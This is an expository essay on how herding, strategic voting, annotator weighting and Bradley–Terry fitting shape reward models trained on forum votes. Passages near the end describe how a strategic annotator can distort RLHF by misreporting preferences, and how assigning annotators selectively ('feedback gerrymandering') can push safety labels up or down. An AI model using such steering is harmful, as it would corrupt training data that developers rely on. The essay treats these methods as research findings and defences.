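On a forum, a comment with many early votes may get more votes later simply because it is good. To separate quality from influence, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly gave new comments on a news site an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote for five months. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments on an unnamed site similar to Reddit. Users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them over 308,000 times, according to Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*.

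The next person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32 percent more likely to up-vote it than if the researchers had left it alone. If 10 in 100 viewers would normally have up-voted a comment, about 13 would have done so after the extra vote. The effect accumulated, and final ratings were 25 percent higher on average.

An extra down-vote had no net effect on final ratings. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that some people followed it with more down-votes while others corrected it with up-votes, and the two responses canceled out.

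The researchers found that the extra votes both changed opinions and led more people to vote. Taylor adds that they found little evidence that an up-vote attracted only people already inclined to be positive. MIT News reports positive herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Guessing from these topics how people vote on personal questions would be risky.

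Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself between September 2013 and January 2014. They randomly up-voted, down-voted or left alone 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then recorded the scores four days later. Their results for comments were nearly the reverse of the earlier ones:

| Experiment | What received the vote | Final score after an up-vote | Final score after a down-vote |
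|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Glenski and Weninger | Posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger | Comments | No clear change | 37% lower |

The way each site ordered comments probably explains part of the difference. Glenski and Weninger note that the site in the earlier experiment put the newest comments first whatever their score, so an extra vote there worked mainly by changing the score people saw. Reddit ranked comments by votes and showed only the top 200 by default. In a long thread, one down-vote could hide a comment, leaving few people to see it and correct the score. Votes on comments also had less effect the later they came.

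These averages are somewhat uncertain because a few comments get very high scores and most get no votes. The lack of votes also makes the order of low-scoring replies unreliable, including in AdvisorQA, a dataset of forum advice. The results suggest that a single early down-vote could bury the reply that would have helped the woman most.

### Seeing how the crowd divided

In an experiment preregistered in July 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether people change their minds about personal conflicts when they see only how others voted. They gave each of 2,159 participants two of the 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. Participants decided whether the asker was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Some then saw what percentage of forum members agreed and disagreed with them, while a control group chose a topic label for the dilemma instead. Everyone then gave a verdict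 and confidence rating again.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it. In the control group, 5.3 percent of judgments weakened, compared with 15.9 percent among participants who saw how the crowd had divided. These participants saw no arguments or new facts about the dilemma. Judgments weakened 27.3 percent of the time when most of the forum disagreed with the participant, and 7.9 percent of the time when most of it agreed.

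Seeing how the votes were divided could also make people more confident. Among judgments that didn't start at full confidence, about 26 percent rose in confidence, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group. Other participants saw how certain the commenters on each side sounded, with or without the division of votes. Their judgments also weakened more often than the control group's, but less often than those of participants who saw only the division.

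People who vote in public threads are therefore probably responding in part to earlier votes. Suppose 57 of the 101 forum members privately think the woman should leave and 44 think she should stay. If four of the 44 switch after seeing that most others disagree, the public result is 61 to 40. A reward model fitted to the public votes would score "leave" 0.42 higher than "stay", compared with 0.26 higher if it were fitted to the private votes.

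The effect may differ in size on a real forum. Participants had to commit to a verdict before seeing anyone else's, whereas forum readers often see the top comment before making up their minds. The experiment also used simple percentages and measured only immediate changes.

A voter who learns that most people disagree with her may have missed something, so it can be reasonable for her to reconsider. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the revised judgments were better or worse, because these dilemmas generally have no answer that anyone can check. But a voter can improve her own judgment by following the crowd and still make her vote less useful to the asker, as Carol did. To learn what people thought of her post, the asker needs the votes they would have cast before seeing the tally.

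Chen and colleagues measured the forum's opinion by counting comments with a verdict label. They ignored upvotes, partly because upvotes tend to be heavily skewed toward the majority or official verdict. That is a sensible choice, but it doesn't remove herding entirely, since many people read other comments before writing their own.

### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which researchers released in 2023 for training reward models, is an early attempt to correct for some of these effects. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, each labeled with the comment users preferred. The researchers chose forums where answers had to be at least partly objective, such as those on cooking, law and human resources, so few of the questions are as personal as the woman's.

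Early comments usually have higher scores because more people have had the chance to see them. Suppose someone posts "leave" at 9 a.m. and someone else posts "stay" at noon. If "leave" gets 300 points and "stay" gets 200, the head start could explain the difference, so the researchers would discard the pair. If the scores are reversed, they would keep the pair, because the later comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes.

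This removes the most obvious advantage of posting early, but it doesn't prevent herding. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit scores are public and that a high score attracts more positive votes. They warn that a model trained on SHP may not predict what people would prefer if they voted independently. A later comment could have overtaken a better one because a lucky first vote moved it up the page.

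The rule also does little when two comments appear almost together. In an example from the dataset's documentation, which DagsHub reproduces, the preferred comment has 340 points and the other has 166, but the preferred one appeared only two seconds later. That delay is too short to be evidence that it won on merit.

The researchers suggest training on pairs where one comment has at least twice the other's score, because these give a stronger signal. That may remove some noise, but herding can widen the gap between scores, so some of the pairs with the widest gaps may be the most distorted. Better accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs wouldn't show whether the filtering had reduced noise or favored distorted pairs, because the test labels come from the same public votes.

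The documentation also contains an error that could mislead anyone copying the method. According to the description, the preferred comment must be the later one, but the formal selection rule requires that it "was written no later than" the other. These requirements conflict unless both comments appeared at the same moment.

The data match the description. In the two-second example, the later comment has the higher score and the "preferred" label. The preferred comment is also the later one in all 25 complete rows shown from a forum for academics on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and in all 22 complete rows of another sample there, which covers three more forums. These rows are a small part of the dataset, but the documentation also defines the time difference between comments as the number of seconds by which the preferred one came later. The formal rule is almost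 certainly a mistake. A developer who followed it would collect the pairs in which the earlier comment was preferred, and introduce the bias that SHP was meant to remove.

### What a data collector can do

The most direct protection is to have people vote privately before they see anyone else's vote. A collector can then show them the tally and ask again, as Chen and colleagues did. The first answers are the votes, and any changes in the second measure the herding. Courts have long used a weaker version. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges couldn't follow senior ones.

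If a forum can't collect private votes, it can hide scores until people have voted. A reader's comment in *Online ‘Likes’ Herd Others to Similar Views* (2013), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, mentions that Reddit can hide comment scores for a set time after posting. A collector should find out whether the forum hid scores and for how long. Hiding them only partly helps if the forum still sorts comments by score, because readers can guess the leader from its position.

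Showing comments in random order deals with that problem. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which random order produced the least biased ratings, though it can make people read a lot of dull material. That may be acceptable to a collector using paid annotators, but a public forum could lose readers.

Another option is to run the same vote in separate groups. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) describes MusicLab, an experiment in which visitors to different "worlds" saw the same songs ranked by their own world's downloads. Some songs were hits in one world and flops in another, although the best songs usually did well and the worst usually did badly. If the woman's question got a clear "leave" in one group and a clear "stay" in another, early votes would be a likely cause.

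When people have already voted in public, a collector can try to estimate each item's exposure. On the technology site Hacker News, Stoddard compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. The median final score was 35 for articles that first appeared on the front page, 5 for those that started on the second page, and 4 for those that started on the third. An article's starting page depended largely on which other articles were competing at the time.

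Stoddard then modeled the number of votes an article would receive in each ten-minute interval. In a slightly simplified form, the model is

$$\text{expected votes}=\exp\bigl(\text{position}+\text{quality}+\beta_1\,\text{age}+\beta_2\log(\text{score})\bigr)$$

Position is the effect of the article's place on the page, age is the time since submission, and score is the visible total. The model estimates quality from the votes that these factors don't explain. For example, if the top place brings four times as many votes as the fifth, an article that gets 10 votes in fifth place is doing better than one that gets 30 at the top, other things being equal.

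Stoddard tested the method on MusicLab data, using songs' popularity in a randomly ordered world as the measure of their quality, and the method recovered that quality well. On Reddit and Hacker News, popularity reflected estimated quality better than he had expected, which is some reassurance that herding doesn't make public scores worthless. But "quality" here means how many votes an article would get with equal exposure and no visible score, so a high-quality reply to the woman could still be bad advice.

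The method also needs repeated observations of each item's votes and position, which nobody can reconstruct from final totals. Anyone collecting votes should therefore record when each person votes and what score, order and comments they can see then.

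## Asking what voters gain from their votes

Collecting votes privately stops forum members from copying one another, but a member who votes alone may still not choose the answer her evidence supports. Game theorists call choosing that answer informative voting, and Condorcet's calculation assumes it. Whether she votes this way depends on what she gains from voting. She may want the woman to make the right decision, but she may also want to encourage her, join the winning side or influence what a future AI model tells people. Even voters who want only the right answer can have a reason to vote against their evidence.

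### Why a tie matters

*Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that informative voting can be irrational even when all voters want the better option to win. A vote changes the result only if it is pivotal, which under majority rule means the other votes are tied. A voter who cares only about the result should therefore ask what would probably be true if the others were tied.

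Suppose three forum members vote on whether the woman should stay in her job or leave, and both answers are equally likely to be right at first. Each member's private evidence points to "stay" with probability 0.9 if staying is right, but to "leave" with probability only 0.6 if leaving is right, perhaps because the job's faults are hard to see from outside. Erin's evidence points to "stay".

1. Erin would see this evidence with probability 0.9 if staying is right and 0.4 if leaving is right. The odds are 2.25 to 1 for staying, so if she were deciding alone, she would choose "stay".
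2. Her vote matters only if the other two members, Frank and Grace, disagree. If both vote on their evidence, they disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if staying is right, and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 if leaving is right.
3. Erin combines her own evidence with the supposed split:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.4}\times\frac{0.18}{0.48}\approx 0.84$$

The odds are now 0.84 to 1 for staying, so Erin should vote "leave". She would also have voted "leave" if her evidence had favored leaving, so the woman learns nothing from Erin's vote.

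Erin's reasoning does help the group if Frank and Grace don't copy it. When all three vote according to their own evidence, the majority is right with probability 0.972 if staying is right and 0.648 if leaving is right, an average of 0.81. When Erin always votes "leave", those figures become 0.81 and 0.84, an average of 0.825. But Frank and Grace can reason the same way, and if all three do, the result is always "leave", which is right only half the time.

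The larger the crowd, the more the supposed tie outweighs Erin's evidence. With 11 voters, a tie among the other ten would make the odds about 60 to 1 for leaving, even though her evidence points to "stay". Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Committee decisions*, prove that if evidence is even slightly more reliable in one direction, informative voting under majority rule stops being rational once the group is large enough. If evidence is equally reliable in both directions, a tie favors neither answer.

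In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) find that this problem arises only when there is some asymmetry between the two answers. One answer may be more likely to be right at the outset or easier to recognize, one mistake may be worse than the other, or the voting rule may favor one side. Questions like the woman's are rarely symmetrical in all these ways.

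### The swing voter's curse

A voter who knows little may do best not to vote. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gives an example that adapts easily to the forum. Suppose everyone starts out 90 percent sure that the woman should stay. At least one member, such as a former coworker, knows the right answer for certain, but nobody knows how many such members there are.

If all the uninformed members vote "stay", one of their votes can change the outcome only if somebody has voted "leave". Only an informed member would do that, so an uninformed vote for "stay" matters only when it is wrong. If the uninformed members all switch to "leave", they have the same reason to switch back. They do best to abstain and let the informed members decide, even though they feel almost sure of the answer and voting takes no effort.

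Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model adds partisans, who support their side whatever the facts. Just enough uninformed voters vote for the side with fewer partisans to offset the other side's advantage, and the rest abstain. For example, suppose 36 percent of the electorate always supports one candidate and 28 percent always supports the other. If a tenth of the remaining voters are informed, about 24 percent of the electorate abstains. In large elections, the winner is almost always the candidate a fully informed electorate would have chosen.

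This may help explain why people already in a voting booth skip some questions. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, even though such proposals come first on the ballot there.

Most voters are partly informed, and *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models this by letting expertise vary by degrees. The least expert voters abstain, but moderately expert ones keep voting however many experts there are, since many weak judgments can still add information to a few strong ones. In the paper's simple examples, 50 to 60 percent of the electorate votes.

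With only a few voters, weak judgments can do harm. In the earlier example, two strangers who are each right with probability 0.6 vote alongside the woman's close friend, who is right with probability 0.9. The strangers outvote the friend only when both disagree with her, and in those cases the odds are 4 to 1 that the friend is right. The strangers would therefore help the woman more by abstaining.

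McMurray points out that a person's decision to vote is informative, and that compulsory voting loses this information. Paid annotators are often effectively required to vote, because they have to pick a reply in every comparison. A "can't tell" option would let them withhold their weakest judgments. Forum members can choose whether to vote, but they probably vote on posts that interest or anger them, so not voting is weak evidence that they know little.

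### Why strategy need not ruin the crowd

Strategic voting doesn't have to make a group less reliable. Odora lists a 1998 paper by Andrew McLennan among the works that reestablished the jury theorem for strategic voters. McLennan assumes that all voters have the same goal and considers the combination of voting strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right. If one voter could improve that chance by changing her strategy, the combination wouldn't be the best. The best combination is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no voter can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

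Informative voting, in which everyone follows their own evidence, is one of the available combinations, so the best equilibrium must be at least as reliable. In the best combination for the three-voter example under majority rule, one member always votes "leave" and the other two follow their evidence. Its reliability is the 0.825 calculated above, compared with 0.81 for informative voting.

But voters may settle on a worse equilibrium. If everyone votes "leave" whatever their evidence, no single voter can change the result, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give a less extreme case with one member who is always right and two who are each right with probability 2/3. If all three vote for what they believe, the majority is right with probability 8/9, and no one member can raise that by voting differently. But if one of the weaker members always votes "leave"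 and the other always votes "stay", their votes cancel out and the third member decides, so the majority is always right. A small committee could arrange this, but strangers on a forum have no practical way to agree on who will vote which way.

Sharing evidence before the vote can help. Laslier and Weibull examine a procedure in which members first report their evidence and then vote. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if all members would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, but it can fail if members differ greatly in how they weigh the two possible mistakes. A forum member who thinks that quitting a steady job is far worse than staying in a bad one may keep quiet about a reason to leave, for fear that it will persuade others.

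McLennan's argument also requires voters to share a goal. In Odora's model, voters in large electorates follow their own preferences when the question may be a matter of taste.

### Whether forum members think about ties

Forum members seem unlikely to ask themselves what would be true if the other hundred votes were tied. McMurray acknowledges that this is a common objection to models of strategic voting, and he cites mixed evidence. Some voters abandon a favorite candidate who seems sure to lose, and participants in several laboratory elections voted strategically. But participants in a very simple experiment by Esponda and Vespa failed to do so.

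McMurray replies that voters don't need to calculate anything, because they can ask which kinds of people ought to vote on a question and then follow their own advice. This is a plausible explanation of why people abstain, since people do say that they don't know enough to have an opinion, but a less plausible explanation of why Erin votes against what she believes.

Forum votes also lack the binding result that the argument depends on. The woman can ignore the majority, look at the percentages or follow a single comment. A vote for "leave" can influence her whether or not the others are tied, so the voter has no special reason to imagine a tie.

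A bot on r/AmItheAsshole attaches a verdict, which is a binding result of a sort, but one vote has little chance of changing it in a long thread. Suppose a simple majority decided the verdict and members' evidence worked as in Erin's case. One vote would then decide the verdict only if the others were tied. If leaving is right, the other 100 votes in a group of 101 would be tied about 1 time in 100. In a group of 1,001, the chance of a tie would be less than 1 in 10 billion.

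Such small chances can restore informative voting. Laslier and Weibull show that if voters even slightly prefer to vote sincerely, they will all do so once the group is large enough, because they have almost nothing to gain from voting strategically. The majority is then almost certain to be right. But the same calculation applies to every other pleasure a vote can bring. In the group of 1,001, a member who cares a million times more about the woman getting the right verdict than about the fun of casting a particular vote would still gain more from the fun.

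### What else a vote can bring

Forum members can get several things from a vote that have little to do with whether it is right:

- **Expressing an attitude.** Someone who hates bad bosses can enjoy voting "leave" on any post about one. Her vote shows what she thinks of bad bosses, but she might have cast it whatever the rest of the post contained.
- **Taking sides.** Some voters may be defending people like themselves, which would fit the gender bias that Hou and colleagues found on r/AmItheAsshole.
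- **Entertainment.** Many readers treat these posts as stories. Quitting makes a better ending than a polite conversation with the manager, and a harsh verdict can be more fun to write than a mild one.
- **Winning approval.** Reddit keeps a public score for each member, called karma, which rises when others upvote what the member writes. A member who wants a higher score has to guess what readers will like, which may differ from what would help the asker.

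Each motive's contribution is hard to measure because an angry vote and a careful one look the same in the tally. The damage depends on whether these motives lead people to vote differently from what their evidence suggests. Someone who enjoys telling people the truth still gives the woman useful information.

### When other motives swamp the evidence

Suppose a randomly chosen member has a 20 percent chance of voting on evidence, and when she does, she has a 60 percent chance of being right. Otherwise she votes by attitude, and 55 percent of attitude votes go to "stay" whatever the facts. Members vote independently, and "stay" and "leave" are equally likely to be right.

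| Voters | Majority right, if staying is right | Majority right, if leaving is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 11 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 101 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 10,001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |

A moderately large crowd does better than a single voter, because the votes based on evidence still affect the result. Because the attitude votes lean slightly toward "stay", a very large crowd says "stay" to everyone, which is no better than tossing a coin. If those votes had split evenly, they would have added only noise, and a large enough crowd would have found the right answer.

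*Mixed Motives and the Optimal Size of Voting Bodies* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) reports a similar result for voters who care about both the outcome and expressing themselves. Even a very small expressive motive significantly affects how people vote, and there is always some range of group sizes over which adding voters makes the group less accurate. Unless the two motives hardly ever conflict, a very large group does no better than a coin flip. The table keeps the share of evidence-based votes at 20 percent, but that share could well fall as a crowd grows, since each member has less influence on the outcome and so less reason not to vote for pleasure.

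People may also want to be on the winning side. This can make votes alike even if nobody sees the tally, because voters can guess what the majority will say. On r/AmItheAsshole, NTA verdicts outnumber YTA verdicts by 4.5 to 1. A member who wants to match the verdict, and knows only this ratio and the post, should expect YTA to win only if the post raises the odds of YTA more than 4.5 times. If the post only doubles those odds, she should still vote NTA.

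*Majority rule when voters like to win* (Callander, 2008) analyzes voters who want both to elect the better candidate and to have voted for the winner. Adding the second desire produces several equilibria, most of which make poor use of what voters know. In some, the voters' information helps to elect the worse candidate. A large majority on a forum with well-known habits may therefore show little more than that members know those habits.

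One remedy is to reward people for being right. Laslier and Weibull find that this can work if there is some chance that the truth and each person's vote will later become public, because voters who care about their reputation then have a reason to vote sincerely. But *When voters like to be right* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2021) shows that rewarding correct votes can also prevent a committee from pooling its information, even though the reward seems to encourage what the committee wants.

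This can happen when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose leaving is right for 25 percent of askers, and each voter's evidence is right with probability 0.7. A voter whose evidence points to "leave" works out that the chance of leaving being right is

$$\frac{0.25\times0.7}{0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0.3}\approx0.44$$

If a developer pays a voter for each correct vote, she should vote "stay", and so should everyone else. The majority is then right for only 75 percent of askers. If 101 voters instead reported which way their evidence pointed, the majority would almost always be right. Laslier and Weibull's more hopeful result does not cover this case, because they assume that a voter's own evidence is strong enough to determine what she believes.

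Each voter sincerely believes that staying is the better bet, so honesty alone wouldn't help here. A developer could learn more from the same people by asking whether anything in the post makes leaving a better idea for this asker than for most. Their answers would record the evidence in the post separately from what they believed beforehand.

### Annotators who want to change a model

When votes become training data, people have a different reason to misreport their views. Every comparison moves a reward model's scores a little, because there is no threshold to cross. Adding one person who prefers "leave" to the 101 forum members raises the best-fitting difference in Bradley–Terry scores from 0.42 to 0.44. An annotator can therefore influence the model even when the other votes aren't tied, and she may be able to increase her influence by exaggerating.

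For example, an annotator might want a model to tell unhappy workers to quit at once. She thinks "find another job first" is better advice than "stay", but she marks it as worse because it is the main rival to the reply she favors.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who misreport their preferences in this way. They call a training method strategyproof if honest answers serve each annotator best, whatever the others report. They prove that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, this annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature of the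 replies that matters to nobody.

Full protection also has a high price. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure a model by its average value to the annotators. For *k* annotators, they prove that any strategyproof method must in the worst case satisfy

$$\frac{\text{average value of the model it produces}}{\text{average value of the best possible model}}\le\frac{1}{k}$$

With ten annotators, the protected method may achieve only a tenth of what was possible, and with 101 annotators only about 1 percent. Collecting more comparisons from each annotator doesn't remove this limit.

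The proof treats the model's possible replies as candidates in an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two candidates. If the model always follows one annotator, it may give replies that all the others dislike. If it is limited to two replies, both may be nearly worthless to everyone, even when a much better reply exists.

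This is a worst case, and the loss may be much smaller in practice. If annotators mostly agree, following one of them does little harm. The theorem is also no obstacle when there are only two options. If each annotator wants the model to say "leave" or "stay", majority rule is already strategyproof, because voting against her favorite can only help the other side. The results don't show how often real annotators try to manipulate a model, and someone paid by the task may not care enough to try.

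Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each annotator's preferences separately and combines them using medians, while allowing for uncertainty. One person can't easily move a median. If five annotators rate the importance of caution at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the last annotator claims 100 instead, the mean rises to 22 and the median stays at 3.

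Under additional assumptions, including one about the range of behavior open to the model, annotators gain less from lying as they label more comparisons. With enough annotators and enough labels from each, the model also approaches the best possible one. To use this method, a developer needs many labels from each person and a record of who supplied each label, neither of which forum totals provide.

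Whoever assigns the work can influence the result, even if every annotator is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, describe two people who can each judge one chatbot reply. Alice is more likely than Bob to call health advice unsafe, but less likely to call political replies unsafe. If Alice gets the health reply and Bob the political one, they will probably give more "unsafe" labels than if they swap, even though both give their true opinions either way.

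Liu and colleagues tested this on existing collections of judgments by using people's past answers to decide whose new answers a model would learn from. In four tests on chatbot safety, the share of replies that the model flagged as unsafe rose by 5 to 63 percentage points, although one of the smaller increases could have been due to chance. In a task about hazards in road videos, they could push the model's ratings either up or down. They reduced this effect by fixing some assignments in advance, under a rule that ignored people's judgments. A developer who gathers votes on questions like the woman's could assign annotators at random and record who judged which question, so that outsiders can check for this kind of steering.

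## Choosing how to count, and how reward training counts

Even if a developer assigns annotators at random and they all vote honestly, the result depends on how the developer counts the votes. Giving every vote equal weight suits some targets much better than others. Reward training also applies a counting rule, even if nobody states it, and this rule can rank replies differently from a majority vote.

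### Weighting voters by competence

Suppose the woman wants to know a fact, such as whether her employer owes her overtime pay, and some of the people she asks know more than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show how much each vote should count if the voters are independent and both answers are equally likely at the outset. The best rule gives a voter with competence *p* the weight

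$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. The reason is that a vote from someone with competence *p* multiplies the odds in favor of her answer by *p*/(1 − *p*). The effects of independent votes multiply together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

A voter with a competence of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, one with 0.6 gets 0.41, and one with 0.5 gets 0. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote from someone who is usually wrong counts for the other answer.

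Shapley and Grofman give an example with two voters who are each right with probability 0.9 and three who are each right with probability 0.6:

| Rule | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One of the two better voters decides | 0.900 |
| Every vote counts equally | 0.877 |
| Votes count by the formula | 0.927 |

With equal votes, the three weaker voters can outvote the two better ones. The best weights let the two better voters decide whenever they agree, and the other three decide only when those two disagree.

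By the same formula, a close friend of the woman with a competence of 0.9 counts for about as much as five and a half strangers with a competence of 0.6. The forum members' lead of 21 votes for leaving would easily outweigh the friend if they were independent, but they all read the same post. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating a group of correlated voters as a single voter, whose competence is the probability that the group's verdict is right. In an earlier example, that probability was 0.8 however large the majority's lead, because that was the chance that the post gave a fair picture. The whole crowd then has a weight of 1.39, so a friend who knows the job at first hand should outweigh all 101 members.

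These weights require an estimate of each voter's competence, usually from a record of past answers. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that no rule based on such records is best for every set of true competences. Short records cause the most trouble. A voter who was right five times out of five has an estimated competence of 1, which would give her infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyze the simpler weight *p* − ½, which stays finite but can't take full advantage of one outstanding voter.

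They also consider a Bayesian approach, which starts from an assumption about how competence varies. If every competence from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, a voter who was right 5 times out of 5 gets a weight of 1.79, and one who was right 45 times out of 50 gets 2.04. The longer record counts for more despite its five mistakes.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for panels of AI models and confirms that equal weights are best when all the models are equally accurate. But weights can't remove errors that voters share, which is why weighting by accuracy helped so little with Kohli's nine judges.

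### Weights for community standards and tastes

A developer who wants to know what a community thinks should not weight votes by competence, because for that purpose an expert's opinion is only one among many. The developer should keep the vote shares, as Coyne advises.

Weights can still correct for an unrepresentative sample. In the data that Hou and colleagues collected from r/AmItheAsshole, women wrote 81 percent of the comments. Suppose 70 percent of women and 50 percent of men would clear a particular asker. About 66 percent of the comments would then clear her, compared with 60 percent of people in a community that was half men. Giving men's votes more weight corrects this, provided the men who comment think like the men who don't.

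On a question of taste, voters who are more likely to resemble the asker should get more weight. Suppose each voter has a 0.9 chance of knowing their own taste. A voter with a 0.8 chance of resembling the asker is then right for the asker with probability 0.74, which gives a weight of 1.05. A voter with a 0.5 chance of resembling the asker gets zero weight. A voter with a 0.3 chance gets a weight of −0.66, because the asker has some reason to avoid what this voter likes.

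These weights are hard to use for the woman's job. The study of people's taste in jokes found that two or three shared opinions are a poor guide to resemblance. The formula also assumes that each voter's resemblance to the asker is independent of the other voters'. But an asker with unusual tastes differs from nearly everyone, so adding up the weights would make her far too confident.

### Inferring competence from agreement

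Often nobody has a record of which voters were right. Anthropologists face this problem when they study a culture without knowing the right answers or which informants to trust. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) estimate both from how often informants agree with each other. This method is called cultural consensus theory.

People who know the answers will agree with one another more than people who are guessing, who agree only by chance. Romney and colleagues cite work by the anthropologist James Boster, who walked members of the Aguaruna, an Amazonian people, through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc. When he repeated the test, the people who agreed most with others were also the most consistent with their own earlier answers, which suggests that they knew the plants.

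In the model, each person has some probability *D* of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses at random. On yes-or-no questions, two people agree whenever both know the answer, and half of the remaining time by luck:

$$\text{agreement}=D_1D_2+\tfrac12(1-D_1D_2)$$

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of their *D* values. Suppose Hana, Ivan and Joan answer a long list of questions about what is acceptable in their office. Hana and Ivan agree 86 percent of the time, Hana and Joan 77 percent, and Ivan and Joan 74 percent, so the three products are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Hana's *D* is the square root of 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, which is 0.9, and the same method gives 0.8 for Ivan and 0.6 for Joan. Including lucky guesses, they are right with probability 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the earlier formula for weights still applies. In familiar domains, Romney and colleagues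 got good results from as few as four informants.

The method needs many questions, so the woman can't use it on a single vote, but a developer with a long record of members' votes could. It assumes that one set of right answers applies to everyone and that, given those answers, people respond independently of one another. It also assumes that the proportion of answers a person knows stays the same across the list, so the questions have to be about equally hard.

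If forum members all repeat the same stock advice, the method will count their agreement as knowledge. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the method to World Values Survey answers from people in ten countries and from ten language models. On some topics, the models scored higher for competence than people did. They caution that such a score reflects closeness to the majority's pattern of answers rather than better knowledge. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus matched the human one on fewer than half of the questions.

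The method also fails when a question has no single answer. If some members value security and others value freedom, people from opposite camps may agree less often than they would by chance, which no single set of right answers can explain. Romney and colleagues say the model doesn't apply in such cases. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) uses a version that allows several sets of right answers. A developer could use it to find that a forum has two camps, but the woman would still have to work out which camp's answers suited her.

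### Asking voters to predict the vote

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that needs only one question. Each voter gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Suppose the woman is salaried and asks whether her employer owes her overtime pay. The right answer is yes, but many people believe that salaried employees never get overtime. Of the 101 members, 60 say no and 41 say yes. The no voters predict that 20 percent will say yes. The yes voters know the mistake is common, so they predict only 30 percent. The average prediction is about 24 percent and the actual share is 41 percent, so the method picks "yes" even though the majority said no.

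To see why this can work, suppose 40 percent of members would say "yes" if that were the right answer and 15 percent would if it weren't. Members who don't know whether "yes" is right should predict a share between 15 and 40 percent. The actual share will then be above the average prediction if "yes" is right and below it if "yes" is wrong, whereas majority rule would pick "no" in both cases.

This argument assumes that there is one right answer, that more people choose an answer when it is right than when it is wrong, and that voters have a good idea of how the votes would divide in each case. It also assumes that they report their answers and predictions honestly. If the woman's post misleads all its readers and none of them suspects it, the method will probably fail, as majority rule would.

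Unlike cultural consensus theory, the method doesn't assume that the consensus answer is right. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) draws this contrast and develops a model that can use people's predictions on one question or many.

But a surprisingly popular answer means little when people are only expressing their own tastes. Suppose 61 members would rather leave a job like the woman's and 40 would rather stay, but the forum has a reputation for telling people to quit, so members predict that 75 percent will vote to leave. "Stay" is then surprisingly popular, with 40 percent of the votes against a predicted 25 percent, but this shows only that members misjudge one another's tastes.

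### How a reward model ranks replies

Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to people's choices may not think of themselves as running an election. Consider three replies to the woman:

- **Validation:** "You're right to be fed up, and you deserve better."
- **A plan:** "Look for another job for three months, then decide."
- **Confrontation:** "Tell your manager today that things must change or you'll quit."

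Suppose 55 percent of voters rank validation first, the plan second and confrontation last. The other 45 percent rank the plan first, confrontation second and validation last. Validation beats each of the other replies 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins every head-to-head majority vote. Everyone prefers the plan to confrontation.

A reward model fitted to these votes puts the plan first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the general rule. It applies when people compare all pairs equally often and training can give each reply any score. If the model predicted that a reply would win less often, on average, than it really does, raising that reply's score would make the recorded votes more probable. If the model predicted too many wins, lowering the score would. At the best fit, the predicted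 and actual rates must therefore be equal for each reply *y*:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z\neq y}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}=\text{average win rate of }y$$

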